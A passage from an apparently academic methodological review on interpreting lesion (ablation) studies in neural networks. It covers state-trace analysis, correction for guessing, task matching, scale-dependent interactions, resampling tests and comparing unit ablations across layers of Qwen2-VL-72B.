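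The first worked example uses the curve $s_{\text{reading}} = s_{\text{reasoning}}^3$. In the plot below, O is the intact network, and A to D are lesions that leave capacities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Reading scores are rounded to the nearest tenth.

```
reading
 1.0 |                                       O
 0.9 |
 0.8 |
 0.7 |                                   A
 0.6 |
 0.5 |
 0.4 |
 0.3 |                           B
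 0.2 |                                   X
 0.1 |                   C
 0.0 |           D
     +---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+---+
     0                  0.5                 1.0
                    reasoning
```

Lesion B, with scores of 0.70 on reasoning and 0.34 on reading, looked selective, but it lies on the plotted curve. Lesion X, with scores of 0.90 and 0.20, lies off the curve. It left reasoning better and reading worse than lesion B did, and no single capacity can explain that reversal.

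Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for this kind of evidence, which they called reversed association, in place of dissociations. They defined it as any relation between two tasks that is not monotonic, meaning that it does not always go in one direction. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain that the two scores must change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. In a lesion study, the first pair is usually the intact network and a lesioned one, since both scores are lower after the lesion. The second pair is two lesions such as B and X. Kadlec and van Rooij add that the second pair is enough if a researcher assumes that every relation involved is increasing.

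Another advantage of the plot is that changing the scale of measurement doesn't affect a reversal, provided the scores stay in the same order, because a reversal depends only on which of two scores is higher. Suppose someone reports the cube root of the reading score. The scores for A, B, C and D become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the same as for reasoning, so the apparent reading deficit disappears. X moves to 0.58, which is still below B's 0.70, so the reversal remains.

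The usual statistical tests lack this property. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, explain that when a standard analysis finds that a treatment affects one task more than another, concluding that there are two underlying processes requires assuming that both scores are the same straight-line function of whatever underlies them. This is rarely plausible for percentages, which have a floor and a ceiling. The reading-lesion study did not test whether the fall in reading differed from the fall in puzzle-solving, but such a test would rely on the same assumption. Even if the difference were highly significant, both tasks could still depend on one resource.

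In a 2005 experiment, people judged whether arguments were logically valid, some of them under time pressure. The pressure made them rely less on logic and more on whether the conclusion was believable, and psychologists took this as evidence for two kinds of thinking. Stephens and colleagues later plotted the judgements made under pressure against those made without it, and the four averages lay very close to a single rising curve. They re-analysed studies from nine papers on reasoning and 28 on category learning, and most of the evidence for two processes disappeared.

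Real scores are noisy, so points will stray from a curve by chance. Stephens and colleagues use a test that first finds the best-fitting set of points that puts all the conditions in the same order on both tasks. It then simulates many data sets in which that common order is true, and checks how often the simulated data fit that order as badly as the real data do. In a lesion study, each lesion would be one condition.

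The two sets of points must also overlap on at least one axis, as Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) require in *State-Trace Analysis*. If every targeted lesion leaves both scores lower than every random lesion does, a rising curve can always connect the two groups, so the results cannot rule out a single kind of damage. A researcher can create overlap by making random lesions of many sizes, so that some harm the control task about as much as the targeted lesion does.

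The plot has to show individual lesions, because the average of two points on a bent curve doesn't lie on the curve. Averaging may have produced the reversal in the reading-lesion study. A similar problem arises in neuropsychology, where Davies reports Alfonso Caramazza's argument that averaging patients makes sense only if their damage is the same in every respect that matters to the theory. Random lesions can hardly meet that condition.

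### What one curve leaves open

A single rising curve is weaker evidence for general damage than it looks. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove that the results fit one rising curve if and only if there are no reversals, where a reversal is a pair of conditions in which one has the higher score on one task and the lower score on the other. To see why, we can order the lesions by the sum of their two scores. If either score fell as the sum rose, the other would have to rise by more, and those two lesions would form a reversal. If there are no reversals, neither score ever falls, so the sum can serve as $r$.

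State-trace analysis can therefore test for a double dissociation but not for a single one. A lesion that lowers reading scores and leaves puzzle scores unchanged still fits one rising curve, however selective it is.

Ashby and Bamber do accept a perfectly level line, where one score never moves while the other falls, as evidence against a single system. They define a single system as one in which any change that affects one task also affects the other. But they admit that it would take a very large sample to tell a level line from one with a tiny slope. Easy test items can also make the line look level, because scores can stay at the ceiling for a while as capacity shrinks.

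Psychologists disagree about whether many single dissociations are stronger evidence than one. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, give them no weight. They argue that the difference between a score that stayed the same and one that moved slightly is too small to support a conclusion, and that a slight movement in one direction fits a single curve while a slight movement in the other contradicts it. On this view, a hundred such results are no better evidence than one. Ashby (2019), in *State-trace analysis misinterpreted and misapplied*, compares the 63 category-learning experiments in the 28 papers to coin tosses. One head is weak evidence that a coin is unfair, but 63 in a row are strong evidence.

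The comparison works only if each result is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If reading is the more fragile task in some network, general damage would also make it suffer more every time, so 63 lesions with that result would not help distinguish the hypotheses. Ashby's examples are better because the theory at issue predicted that delayed feedback would harm one kind of category learning more, and that a second task occupying working memory would harm the other more. For lesions, too, a record of correct predictions would be impressive mainly if some of them were that the usually less fragile task would suffer more.

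Two or more quantities can also produce one curve, and Dunn and colleagues list three ways this can happen. The experiment may have changed only one of the quantities, it may have changed them in step, or the two tasks may depend on the same combination of them.

The second possibility can mislead anyone who studies a lesion by making it bigger. Suppose word-selective units supply both general capacity $r$ and something specific to reading, $q$. As the lesion grows, $r$ and $q$ shrink together, and the scores trace one curve from the intact network to total failure. The damage is selective, but the plot cannot show it. Only a lesion that changes the proportion of $r$ to $q$, such as one made to other units, can move the network off that curve.

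Ashby and Bamber's thought experiment with a cannon illustrates the third. They imagine varying the angle of the barrel, the amount of powder and the weight of the ball, and recording how high each shot goes, how long it stays up and how far it travels. In their formulas, which leave out air resistance, the height $h$ and the time $t$ both depend only on the ball's initial upward speed $v$:

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2g}, \qquad t = \frac{2v}{g}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = \frac{g\,t^2}{8},$$

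where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Every shot falls on the same curve when height is plotted against time, although the shots differ in both speed and direction. The second quantity comes to light only when distance is added. In the same way, two tests that draw on reading and general capacity in the same mixture would hide a selective lesion, and a third test might expose it.

*Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* (2022), a study of how Chinese participants recognise faces of their own and other races, recommends plotting the same data twice, with a different factor separating the conditions each time. If the second plot is not a single curve, one underlying variable is not enough to explain the data, even if the first plot is a single curve.

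### What two curves leave open

When the points do not fit one rising curve, either more than one quantity varied or the assumption that scores rise with capacity was wrong. The second possibility started a long argument. In *Is state-trace analysis an appropriate tool* (2014), Gregory Ashby objected to using the method to count cognitive systems. According to Dunn and colleagues, he objected partly because performance often peaks at a middle value of an underlying variable. A plot can then bend back on itself even though only one quantity varied. Ashby and Bamber later gave an example from a standard model of how people categorize objects. When a task requires equal attention to two features, performance improves as attention to the first feature rises to one half, and then gets worse.

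Dunn and colleagues reply that some such assumption is unavoidable, because no experimental result means very much if a measure can go down when the thing it measures goes up. They consider a rising relation a mild assumption, much milder than the linear relation assumed in the usual tests.

For most lesions this seems right, since damage normally makes a network worse, but it is not certain. The reading-lesion study found that sentence comprehension scores rose after the lesion, and a single kind of damage might remove something useful and something harmful at once. Kadlec and van Rooij show how this could mislead with a small example in which a score is the sum of two quantities, $p$ and $-p^2$, so one falls as the other rises. The score increases until $p$ reaches 0.5 and then decreases, though it depends on $p$ alone. Before relying on a reversal, it is therefore worth checking whether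 either score ever improves as a lesion grows.

Even a secure reversal shows only how many quantities are involved, not how many systems. Ashby and Bamber prove that, except for horizontal and vertical lines, any plot from a one-system model could also have come from a model with several systems, and vice versa. The flight of a cannonball shows why systems are hard to count. One observer might call it a single process governed by Newton's laws. A second might count two processes, one that sets the initial speed and one that sets the direction. A third might also count two, but mean the vertical and horizontal motion. All three accept the same equations. Dunn and colleagues, who are in the other camp, agree that no statistical method can count systems while "system" has no agreed definition.

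Chater and Ganis had already tried a case with a known answer. They took a simple electronic memory circuit of seven logic gates, which can either repeat each incoming symbol or hold on to one of them, and damaged it in every possible way. Five lesions abolished only the repeating, nine only the holding, and 16 both. At the coarsest level, the circuit has one part that lets symbols in and another that stores them, and both tasks use both parts. Yet a neuropsychologist would be tempted to infer from the lesion results that each task has its own module.

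This limit is less serious for the dispute between selective impairment and general damage than it was for the psychologists. That dispute is about how many quantities the lesions vary, which a state-trace plot can test. But a reversal doesn't identify the second quantity. It might be something reading depends on, or a second form of general damage like the one in Bullinaria's simulations.

Yeates and colleagues tested the method on networks whose workings they knew completely. They trained simple recurrent networks, which feed their own previous internal state back in as input, on sequences made up of two symbols. For some networks, every third symbol tended to match the one two places before it, and for others it tended to differ. They plotted learning of the first rule against learning of the second at seven stages of training, separately for learning rates of 0.15 and 0.4. They expected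 the points for both rates to fall on a single curve, because the learning rate only controls how much the weights change at each step, but the points formed two curves. A simpler network, with one layer of adjustable weights and no feedback, produced a single curve.

The result is less surprising given that two quantities varied between the points, the learning rate and the amount of training. In the simpler network, a high learning rate with little training seems to have much the same effect as a low rate with a lot of training, so both reduce to a single quantity, how much the network has learned. In the recurrent network, the two layers of weights and the feedback loop respond differently to a change in learning rate, so the rate and the amount of training have distinct effects. The statistical support is weaker than it looks in the plot, because Yeates and colleagues tested whether adding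 the learning rate improved a straight-line fit to 14 points, and points on a single bent curve might pass that test too. If their interpretation is correct, though, changing one global setting was enough to move a network off its curve, even though no part of the network was dedicated to either rule.

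## When are two tasks matched well enough to compare their decline?

A state-trace plot avoids comparing the sizes of two declines, but most lesion studies compare them and infer selectivity when the score on the target task falls further than the score on the control. That inference is justified only if the same loss of ability would lower both scores by the same amount. The tasks Honarmand and colleagues used differ in several ways that make this unlikely.

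| | ROAR | RAVEN | Kempler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | one letter string | a puzzle with five options | two pictures |
| Possible answers | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Score from pure guessing | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Answer requested | real or pseudo word, in any wording | one digit | a reason, then a set sentence |

### Guessing hides more of the loss when there are two answers

Suppose that a model truly solves a share $p$ of the items and guesses evenly among $k$ answers on the rest. Its expected score is

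$$s = p + \frac{1-p}{k}.$$

If a lesion reduces $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 on both tasks, ROAR drops from 95% to 75% and RAVEN from 92% to 60%. RAVEN seems to decline much faster, by 32 points against 20, although the model has lost the same share of each task. RAVEN also fell faster than ROAR when Honarmand and colleagues lesioned the other three types of layer, and guessing could account for some of that gap.

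For the word-selective lesion, the bias is in the opposite direction. ROAR reading scores fell further than RAVEN scores even though guessing limits the drop on ROAR more, so the true difference is probably larger than the reported one.

The same adjustment makes the declines in the random-unit control look unequal. Honarmand and colleagues say this control affected reading and visual reasoning equally, because both scores fell by 21%. If that means 21 percentage points, the share of items truly solved fell by 42 points in reading (ROAR) and 26 in visual reasoning (RAVEN). If it means 21% of the intact score, and the intact scores were 95% and 92%, the share solved fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in reading and from 0.90 to 0.66 in visual reasoning. Either way, random damage seems to have harmed reading more, as we would expect if reading is the more fragile task in this model. The averages are too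 noisy to be sure, but equal drops in score on these two tasks are not evidence of equal damage.

Solving the equation for $p$ gives the usual correction for guessing:

$$p = \frac{s - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, applies this formula question by question because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, instead awards a point for each right answer and deducts $1/(k-1)$ for each wrong one. The two methods agree. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 five-choice puzzles right loses 40/4 = 10 points, which leaves 50 out of 100, and the formula also gives 0.5.

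Researchers can also change the tasks so that a guess is equally likely to be right in each. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes pooling the options of several questions. Five questions with four options each then share 20 candidate answers, and a guess succeeds one time in 20 instead of one in four. Pooling wouldn't work for ROAR, where every item has the same two answers. But each item could instead show five letter strings and ask which one is a real word, which would lower the guessing rate to RAVEN's 20%.

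### Blank answers break the correction

The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly on items it can't solve. *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that a language model scored below chance on a set of yes/no questions, matching the score from always answering "no". Giving a constant answer matters little on ROAR, where half the strings are real words, because it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Unusable answers are more of a problem. Honarmand and colleagues list blank outputs, strings of Chinese characters and refusals to commit to an answer among the lesioned model's wrong answers.

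Suppose that a share $u$ of all items get an unusable answer, that the model couldn't have solved any of them, and that the researchers mark them wrong. The score becomes

$$s = p + \frac{1-p-u}{k},$$

and the correction for guessing then returns $p - u/(k-1)$ instead of $p$. With two possible answers, it subtracts the whole of $u$. With five, it subtracts a quarter.

For example, a lesioned model might solve half the items on each task, leave 30% blank and guess on the rest. It would score 60% on ROAR and 54% on RAVEN, which the correction turns into 0.20 and 0.425. Reading would then appear far more impaired, even though the model solved the same share of items on both tasks. A model that solved nothing, left 30% blank and guessed on the rest would score 35% on ROAR and 14% on RAVEN. Both scores are below chance, so the corrected values are negative.

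One task may also produce more blanks because of the kind of answer it requires. A lesion that made it hard for the model to write a coherent sentence could ruin its ROAR answers but leave its single-digit RAVEN answers intact. The Kempler result counts against this as the main explanation, because that task requires the most writing and its score rose. However, the study gives examples of unusable answers but not their frequency, so how much they contributed to the 32% fall in reading is unknown.

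The simplest fix is to report unusable answers separately and give each one the expected score of a guess, $1/k$, which makes the correction valid again. Researchers can also ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers. This eliminates unusable answers but can introduce bias. *SwaFlow* divided such scores by the length of each option because the shortest option otherwise tended to score highest. Labels of equal length, such as A and B, would largely avoid this problem.

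### The more sensitive test shows the larger deficit

Two tasks need to match in *discriminating power*, the ability to separate more able people from less able ones, as well as in guessing rate. In 1973 the psychologists Chapman and Chapman argued that most studies claiming a specific cognitive deficit in patients used tests that differed in discriminating power. Because the patients tended to do worse at everything, a general deficit would look specific to whatever the more discriminating test measured.

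Part of the reason is measurement error. A test's reliability $\rho$ is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between people, as *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* defines it. Let $\sigma_T$ be the spread of true scores and $\sigma_X$ the spread of observed ones, so that $\rho = \sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2$. If patients are $d$ true standard deviations below normal on both abilities, their deficit in units of the observed spread is

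$$\frac{d\,\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = d\sqrt{\rho}.$$

If patients have lost the same amount of two abilities ($d = 1$ for both), a test with a reliability of 0.81 shows a deficit of 0.9, and one with a reliability of 0.36 shows a deficit of 0.6.

Difficulty matters too. In a common model of test items, someone of ability $\theta$ solves an item of difficulty $\delta$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}.$$

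Suppose damage lowers ability from 4 to 3. The chance of success then falls from 98% to 95% on an item of difficulty 0, and from 73% to 50% on an item of difficulty 3. The same loss of ability lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points on the easy item and 23 on the hard one. This is a ceiling effect, and RAVEN's easy section is an obvious place to expect one. In a floor effect, a score already close to chance has little room to fall.

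*Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* suggests that ceiling effects can shrink the measured gap between two impairments. People with these disorders were more impaired at judging emotions in faces than at making other judgements about faces. This gap was 0.22 standard deviations when the tasks were clear of the ceiling, but only 0.06 when they were close to it. The difference between those two figures narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

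Chapman and Chapman recommended matching two tests on their reliability, the shape of the score distribution, and the mean, variance and shape of the distribution of item difficulty. They wanted researchers to match the tests using only healthy people. This makes sense, because adjusting the items until patients did equally well on both tests would remove the deficit the researchers were looking for.

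There is no agreed shortcut for matching tasks. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* estimates each test's true-score variance by multiplying the variance of its scores by its reliability. The estimates were about 33 for a verbal memory task and 49 for a spatial one. The researchers treated the tasks as equally sensitive because the difference was not significant, but with 24 participants that is weak evidence of equality. A simulation study, *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), found that true-score variance explained only about 10% of the variance it was meant to predict.

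Reliability describes differences within a population, but a lesion study of neural networks usually has only one intact network. Random lesions could supply the population. A researcher might make 50 of them in various sizes, divide each task's items into two halves, and check whether the lesions that lower scores on one half also lower scores on the other. *Post-stroke lesion correlates of errors in verbal and spatial production tasks* uses the same split-half check for its tests on people, and reports reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.97 for two of its measures. The researcher could then pick items so that reading and puzzles decline about equally under random damage, and test the targeted lesion on new items of the same kinds. If reading still declined more, it would be harder to explain the difference by saying that reading is more fragile. Bullinaria's simulations are a reason to use more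 than one kind of random damage, since the relative fragility of two tasks can depend on how the damage is done.

### Laws's missing baselines

Neuropsychologists faced a more basic version of this problem with patients who seemed to have lost the names of living things but not of nonliving things, or the reverse. Laws (2005), in *Illusions of Normality*, reviewed 33 case studies of such patients. In 22 of the studies, the researchers simply compared the patient's two scores with each other. Only seven studies compared the patient's naming with that of healthy people in the analysis.

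The invented percentages below show what can go wrong if healthy people find the living things easier to name, as Laws found with well-matched pictures.

| | Living | Nonliving | Apparent deficit | Loss on living / nonliving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 90 | 70 | | |
| Patient 1 | 60 | 60 | none | 30 / 10 |
| Patient 2 | 70 | 50 | nonliving | 20 / 20 |
| Patient 3 | 65 | 60 | nonliving | 25 / 10 |

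Patient 1 has a deficit that the direct comparison doesn't show, and patient 2 has no selective deficit. Patient 3 has lost more of the living things, despite appearing to have trouble with the nonliving ones.

Testing healthy people doesn't help much if they get nearly everything right. Laws and colleagues had found that pictures this easy exaggerated the number of Alzheimer's patients with a deficit for living things and hid deficits for nonliving things. Some patients showed opposite deficits on two sets of pictures. Laws therefore proposed three minimum requirements: suitable healthy controls, control scores below ceiling, and a comparison of the patient's difference score with the spread of the controls' difference scores. None of the 33 case studies met a standard like this.

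Other neuropsychologists objected in commentaries published alongside the paper. Capitani and Laiacona cited their own data from 60 healthy elderly people, but Laws replied that these people had scored at ceiling. Marshall and Gurd worried that harder pictures would push patients' scores to the floor. In response, Laws cited a test on which Alzheimer's patients had scored 25% and healthy people 75%, clear of both limits. Marshall and Gurd also argued that some failures, such as drawing a clock face with only the numbers 12 and 1 to 6, are so extreme that nobody needs a control group. Laws accepted that such cases can be useful but thought them rare, and they don't help in telling which of two scores fell further.

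Researchers can test a network before they lesion it, an advantage they lack with a patient. Honarmand and colleagues did so, which removes the errors in the table but not the ceiling effect. Their study also doesn't meet the last of Laws's requirements, a spread of differences among healthy people. The nearest equivalent for a network would be the spread, across random lesions, of the difference between the fall in ROAR and the fall in RAVEN. If the word-selective lesion produced a larger difference than nearly all the random ones, that would be much better evidence than two separate averages.

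### Twelve puzzles

On a test of 12 items, each item is worth 8.3 percentage points. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

At a score of 75%, the standard error is 12.5 points for the 12 puzzles and 4.3 points for the 100 ROAR words. Correcting for guessing stretches the scale, which increases these errors to 15.6 and 8.7 points.

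Even these figures understate the uncertainty in short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals built from the standard error contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every item right, because the standard error is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which uses a slightly more elaborate formula, or a simple Bayesian interval.

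By the Wilson method, 9 right answers on the 12 RAVEN puzzles are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 47% to 91%, and 12 right answers are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 76%. On the 100 ROAR words, a score of 75% gives a narrower range of 66% to 82%. A moderate loss of puzzle-solving ability could therefore easily go undetected even if the RAVEN score stays stable. Fixing this requires more puzzles rather than more lesions.

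### A difference that depends on the scale

Even with perfect measurements, a difference between two declines can vanish when the scale changes, as it did when taking cube roots removed an apparent reading deficit in the state-trace example. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a lesion lowers the score on one task more than on another. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the probability of recall fell more steeply over time under one condition than under another. Whether people forgot faster under that condition depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of the memory. Loftus drew four plausible curves linking the two. Forgetting was faster under that condition with two of the curves, equally fast with the third, and slower with the fourth.

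The easy and hard items above follow the same pattern. After the lesion, the hard item fell far more than the easy one in percentage points, but both fell by exactly 1 in log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, so the interaction disappears on that scale.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus. On a 100-kilometre trip, the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h.

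Some interactions, like the reversals in a state-trace plot, survive any such change that keeps the scores in order. Loftus showed that these are the interactions whose lines cross on a graph. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant interactions in one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were clearly of this kind. Many others were borderline, meaning that one of the effects appeared to be exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against relying on such a zero when scores are close to chance or to the ceiling, where a test can easily miss a small effect.

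The contrast between ROAR and RAVEN is borderline because it depends on the RAVEN score not having changed. The contrast between ROAR and Kempler is firmer in this respect because one score fell and the other rose, and rescaling scores with an increasing function cannot turn a rise into a fall.

Crossing lines are less conclusive in a lesion study than in Loftus's experiment, where every score was on the same scale. If scores fell from 95% to 60% on ROAR, a reading test, and from 90% to 80% on RAVEN, a puzzle test, the lines would cross. But the curve linking ability to score may differ between the two tests, so those falls could reflect equal losses of ability.

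A more sophisticated statistical test doesn't remove the problem of scale. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022), in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*, warn that analysts can find interactions that don't exist if their model treats the outcome's scale wrongly. It is sensible to compare the tasks in both percentage points, corrected for guessing, and log-odds, and to distrust a difference that appears on only one scale.

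### Testing the difference itself

Honarmand and colleagues did not test whether reading fell further than puzzle-solving. *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition*, a study of people who cannot recognise faces, does directly test whether their deficit is larger for faces than for objects.

For lesions, let $a_i$ be 1 if the intact model gets item $i$ right and 0 if not, and let $a_{il}$ be the same for the model with lesion $l$. With $L$ lesions, $n_T$ target items and $n_C$ control items, the difference in decline is

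$$D = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in T}(a_i - a_{il}) - \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{j \in C}(a_j - a_{jl})\right].$$

The uncertainty in $D$ has two sources, the choice of lesions and the choice of test items, since a different choice of either would have given a different value. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) devised a method for a similar problem. They had trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and they wanted conclusions that would hold for new copies and new test items. Their Multi-Bootstrap draws a new sample of copies from the original 25, with repeats allowed, separately draws a new sample of test items, and recalculates the result. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the recalculated results shows how much the original result could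 have varied by chance.

Lesions can be resampled in place of the copies. Each round would draw 20 lesions from the 20, 100 words from the 100 and 12 puzzles from the 12, all with replacement, and compute $D$ again. The resampling has to keep each item's intact and lesioned answers together, and each lesion's results on both tasks together, because much of the noise then cancels out. If the middle 95% of the $D$ values lie above zero, the extra decline on the target task is larger than chance would explain. Running the same procedure on the random lesions gives a second $D$, and the claim that word-selective units are special depends on the difference between the two.

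Suppose that the lesion in the reading study makes the model fail 32 words it used to get right and get right 2 it used to fail, while one puzzle changes in each direction. Reading falls by 30 points with a standard error of 5, and puzzles by 0 with a standard error of 12. The difference is 30 points with a standard error of about 13, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 55. The reading deficit would still be larger, but the size of the difference would be very uncertain, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from the puzzles.

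Resampling can't make up for a test that is too short. If no RAVEN puzzle's result changed after any lesion, every new sample would also show no change, and the estimated uncertainty would be zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from resampling were too narrow on small tests, as were those from the standard error.

### A better-matched pair

Many of these problems would shrink if the control task copied the reading task but used something other than words. In place of ROAR's letter string, a control could show a single black silhouette and ask whether it is a real object or a made-up one. The face-recognition study used an object-decision task with silhouettes as its comparison. The reading and control tasks would then both have one item per image, two possible answers, nearly the same prompt and replies of the same length. With 200 items in each task, half of them real, a score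 of 75% would have a standard error of about 3 points on either task.

The two tasks should also be equally hard for the intact model. *The Perfect Match!*, a guide to choosing comparison groups in research on children, describes how researchers did this with people. They built a social and a non-social version of a picture-matching task, adjusted them until typical participants did equally well on both, and only then gave them to autistic participants. For a network, a researcher could make the non-words more or less like real words, and the invented objects more or less like real ones, until the intact model scored about 85% on both tasks, with a similar mix of easy and hard items. The final test would need new items, because a set chosen to give equal scores will do so partly by luck.

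Close matching can cause problems too. One of the studies in Laws's review matched its pictures on 17 properties, and Laws wondered whether sets chosen so strictly still represented living and nonliving things in general. A control can also resemble the target too closely. If the shapes were strings of unfamiliar symbols instead of silhouettes, the word-selective units might help to process them as well, and a lesion specific to strings of symbols would lower both scores and look like general damage. Silhouettes are less likely to cause this problem, but telling "golve" from "glove" depends on the order of small parts, while recognising a silhouette mostly doesn't. A lesion that impaired only the model's ability to process order would therefore still look like a reading deficit, so it would be worth running both controls.

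## What makes lesions in different layers comparable?

Honarmand and colleagues lesioned four types of layer in Qwen2-VL-72B, and reading declined faster than puzzle-solving only when the lesions were in the decoder's MLPs. This could reflect what the layers do, or a difference in the size or kind of lesion. Researchers can set the size of a lesion exactly, but they first have to decide what "the same size" means in layers that are built differently.

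### Counting units

The reading lesion covered 6.89% of the decoder's MLP units. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists 80 decoder blocks with 29,568 of these units each, so the lesion switched off

$$0.0689 \times 80 \times 29{,}568 \approx 163{,}000 \text{ units.}$$

The other three types of layer are much smaller. In the model code from Hugging Face (2024), the projection layer has two steps, the first four times as wide as the vision encoder and the second as wide as the decoder. The vision encoder has 32 blocks of width 1,280 by default, according to the documentation of EasyDeL, a software library.

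| Lesioned output | Units | 6.89% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention | 32 × 1,280 = 40,960 | 2,822 |
| Projection layer | 5,120 + 8,192 = 13,312 | 917 |
| Decoder attention | 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 | 45,154 |
| Decoder MLP (gate) | 80 × 29,568 = 2,365,440 | 162,979 |

(Some compressed copies of the model list 29,696 MLP units per block. A note in Qwen's repository on Hugging Face explains that the developers padded the layers with zeros to split the work among eight processors, so the extra units do nothing.)

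Lesioning an equal number of units in each layer is impossible because the projection layer has less than a tenth of the 163,000 units, and the encoder's attention outputs have about a quarter.

Lesioning an equal fraction of each layer is at least possible, but the same fraction can do very different amounts of harm in different layers. The decoder lesion affected 80 consecutive blocks, while an image passes through the projection layer only once. If each lesioned block let through 99% of a signal, only $0.99^{80}$, or about 45%, would remain after all 80. The real loss should be smaller, because each block adds to a running total instead of replacing it, but small losses can still accumulate.

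Layers also differ in how many units they can lose before the model fails. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, asked two smaller vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, to describe photographs of ten kinds of object. They ranked the units in each component by estimated importance and switched them off, most important first, until the model failed. In LLaVA's language decoder, switching off five of about 352,000 gate units stopped the model from producing any text. In its projection layer, they had to switch off between 61% and 97% of the units, depending on the object, before the descriptions matched the photographs no better than chance.

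### Units of different kinds

Zeroing a unit also does something different in each type of layer. In the decoder's MLP, each hidden neuron $j$ multiplies a fixed vector $w_j$ by its current activity $a_j$ and adds the result to the running total:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\,w_j, \qquad a_j(x) = \sigma\big(g_j(x)\big)\,u_j(x).$$

Here $g_j$ is the neuron's gate output and $u_j$ its up-projection output. Zeroing $g_j$ removes the neuron's contribution, a vector with 8,192 entries, from the total and leaves the block's other 29,567 neurons unchanged.

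A unit in the attention output is one coordinate of what a block's attention layer adds to the residual stream. Zeroing it removes a small part of the output of all 64 attention heads but doesn't disable any of them. It also leaves in place whatever earlier blocks added to the same coordinate.

The projection layer's second step outputs the image vectors. No earlier contribution is added to these outputs, so zeroing one of the step's units erases a coordinate from every image vector. The first step's units are hidden neurons, more like those in the MLP, so a lesion of "projection-layer units" can mix two kinds of unit.

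Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, lesioned another kind of unit, the coordinates of the running total after each block. They selected coordinates that respond differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Zeroing one of these coordinates deletes everything the blocks have written to it so far, so zeroing 1% of them is a much more drastic lesion than zeroing 1% of the hidden neurons in an MLP.

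Gate units add a complication because their outputs pass through a nonlinear function before affecting anything else. Suppose a gate unit averages −5 for words and −10 for other pictures. It could rank high on a localiser that uses the gate outputs directly. But the function turns those values into about −0.03 and −0.0005, so the neuron is nearly inactive in both cases and zeroing it changes almost nothing. Some of the 163,000 units may be like this, which would make the effective lesion smaller than 163,000 units.

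### The layer that all image information crosses

For a small image like those described earlier, Qwen2-VL's decoder receives all its information about the picture through the 64 vectors from the projection layer. Destroying that layer would leave the model unable to read from images, solve visual puzzles or match sentences to pictures. Someone who tested only one of these tasks would find that the layer is necessary for it, but this wouldn't show that the layer is specialised for that task. The optic nerve is similarly necessary for reading, but it carries other visual information too.

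A narrow layer isn't necessarily fragile, though. LLaVA's projection layer has 4,096 units, and the model could still describe the photographs after losing more than half of them. The vision encoder failed sooner, after losing 17% to 30%. InstructBLIP links its encoder and decoder with a small transformer called a Q-Former, which failed after losing 0.33% to 1.63%. So if all image information passes through a layer, we know what happens when the whole layer is removed, but very little about the effect of removing 7% of it.

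Differences in how the units were ranked may explain part of the contrast between the two models. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's units by the size of their activity alone, and InstructBLIP's by activity multiplied by a gradient, which measures how strongly the model's error responds to a unit. The second method may have reached the harmful units sooner. But the ranking is unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, because the two vision encoders failed after losing broadly similar fractions of their units (8% to 26% for InstructBLIP's).

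### Spreading a lesion over depth

Two lesions of the same size can also fall on different layers, and some layers may be more sensitive than others. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, avoided this problem by taking the same share from every layer. They ranked the weights of six language models by importance for English, Chinese and French. One lesion zeroed the top 1% of weights important to all three languages, separately in each layer and each type of component. Three more did the same for weights important mainly to one language, and a control zeroed random weights. They then checked how well the models' internal vectors predicted the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince*.

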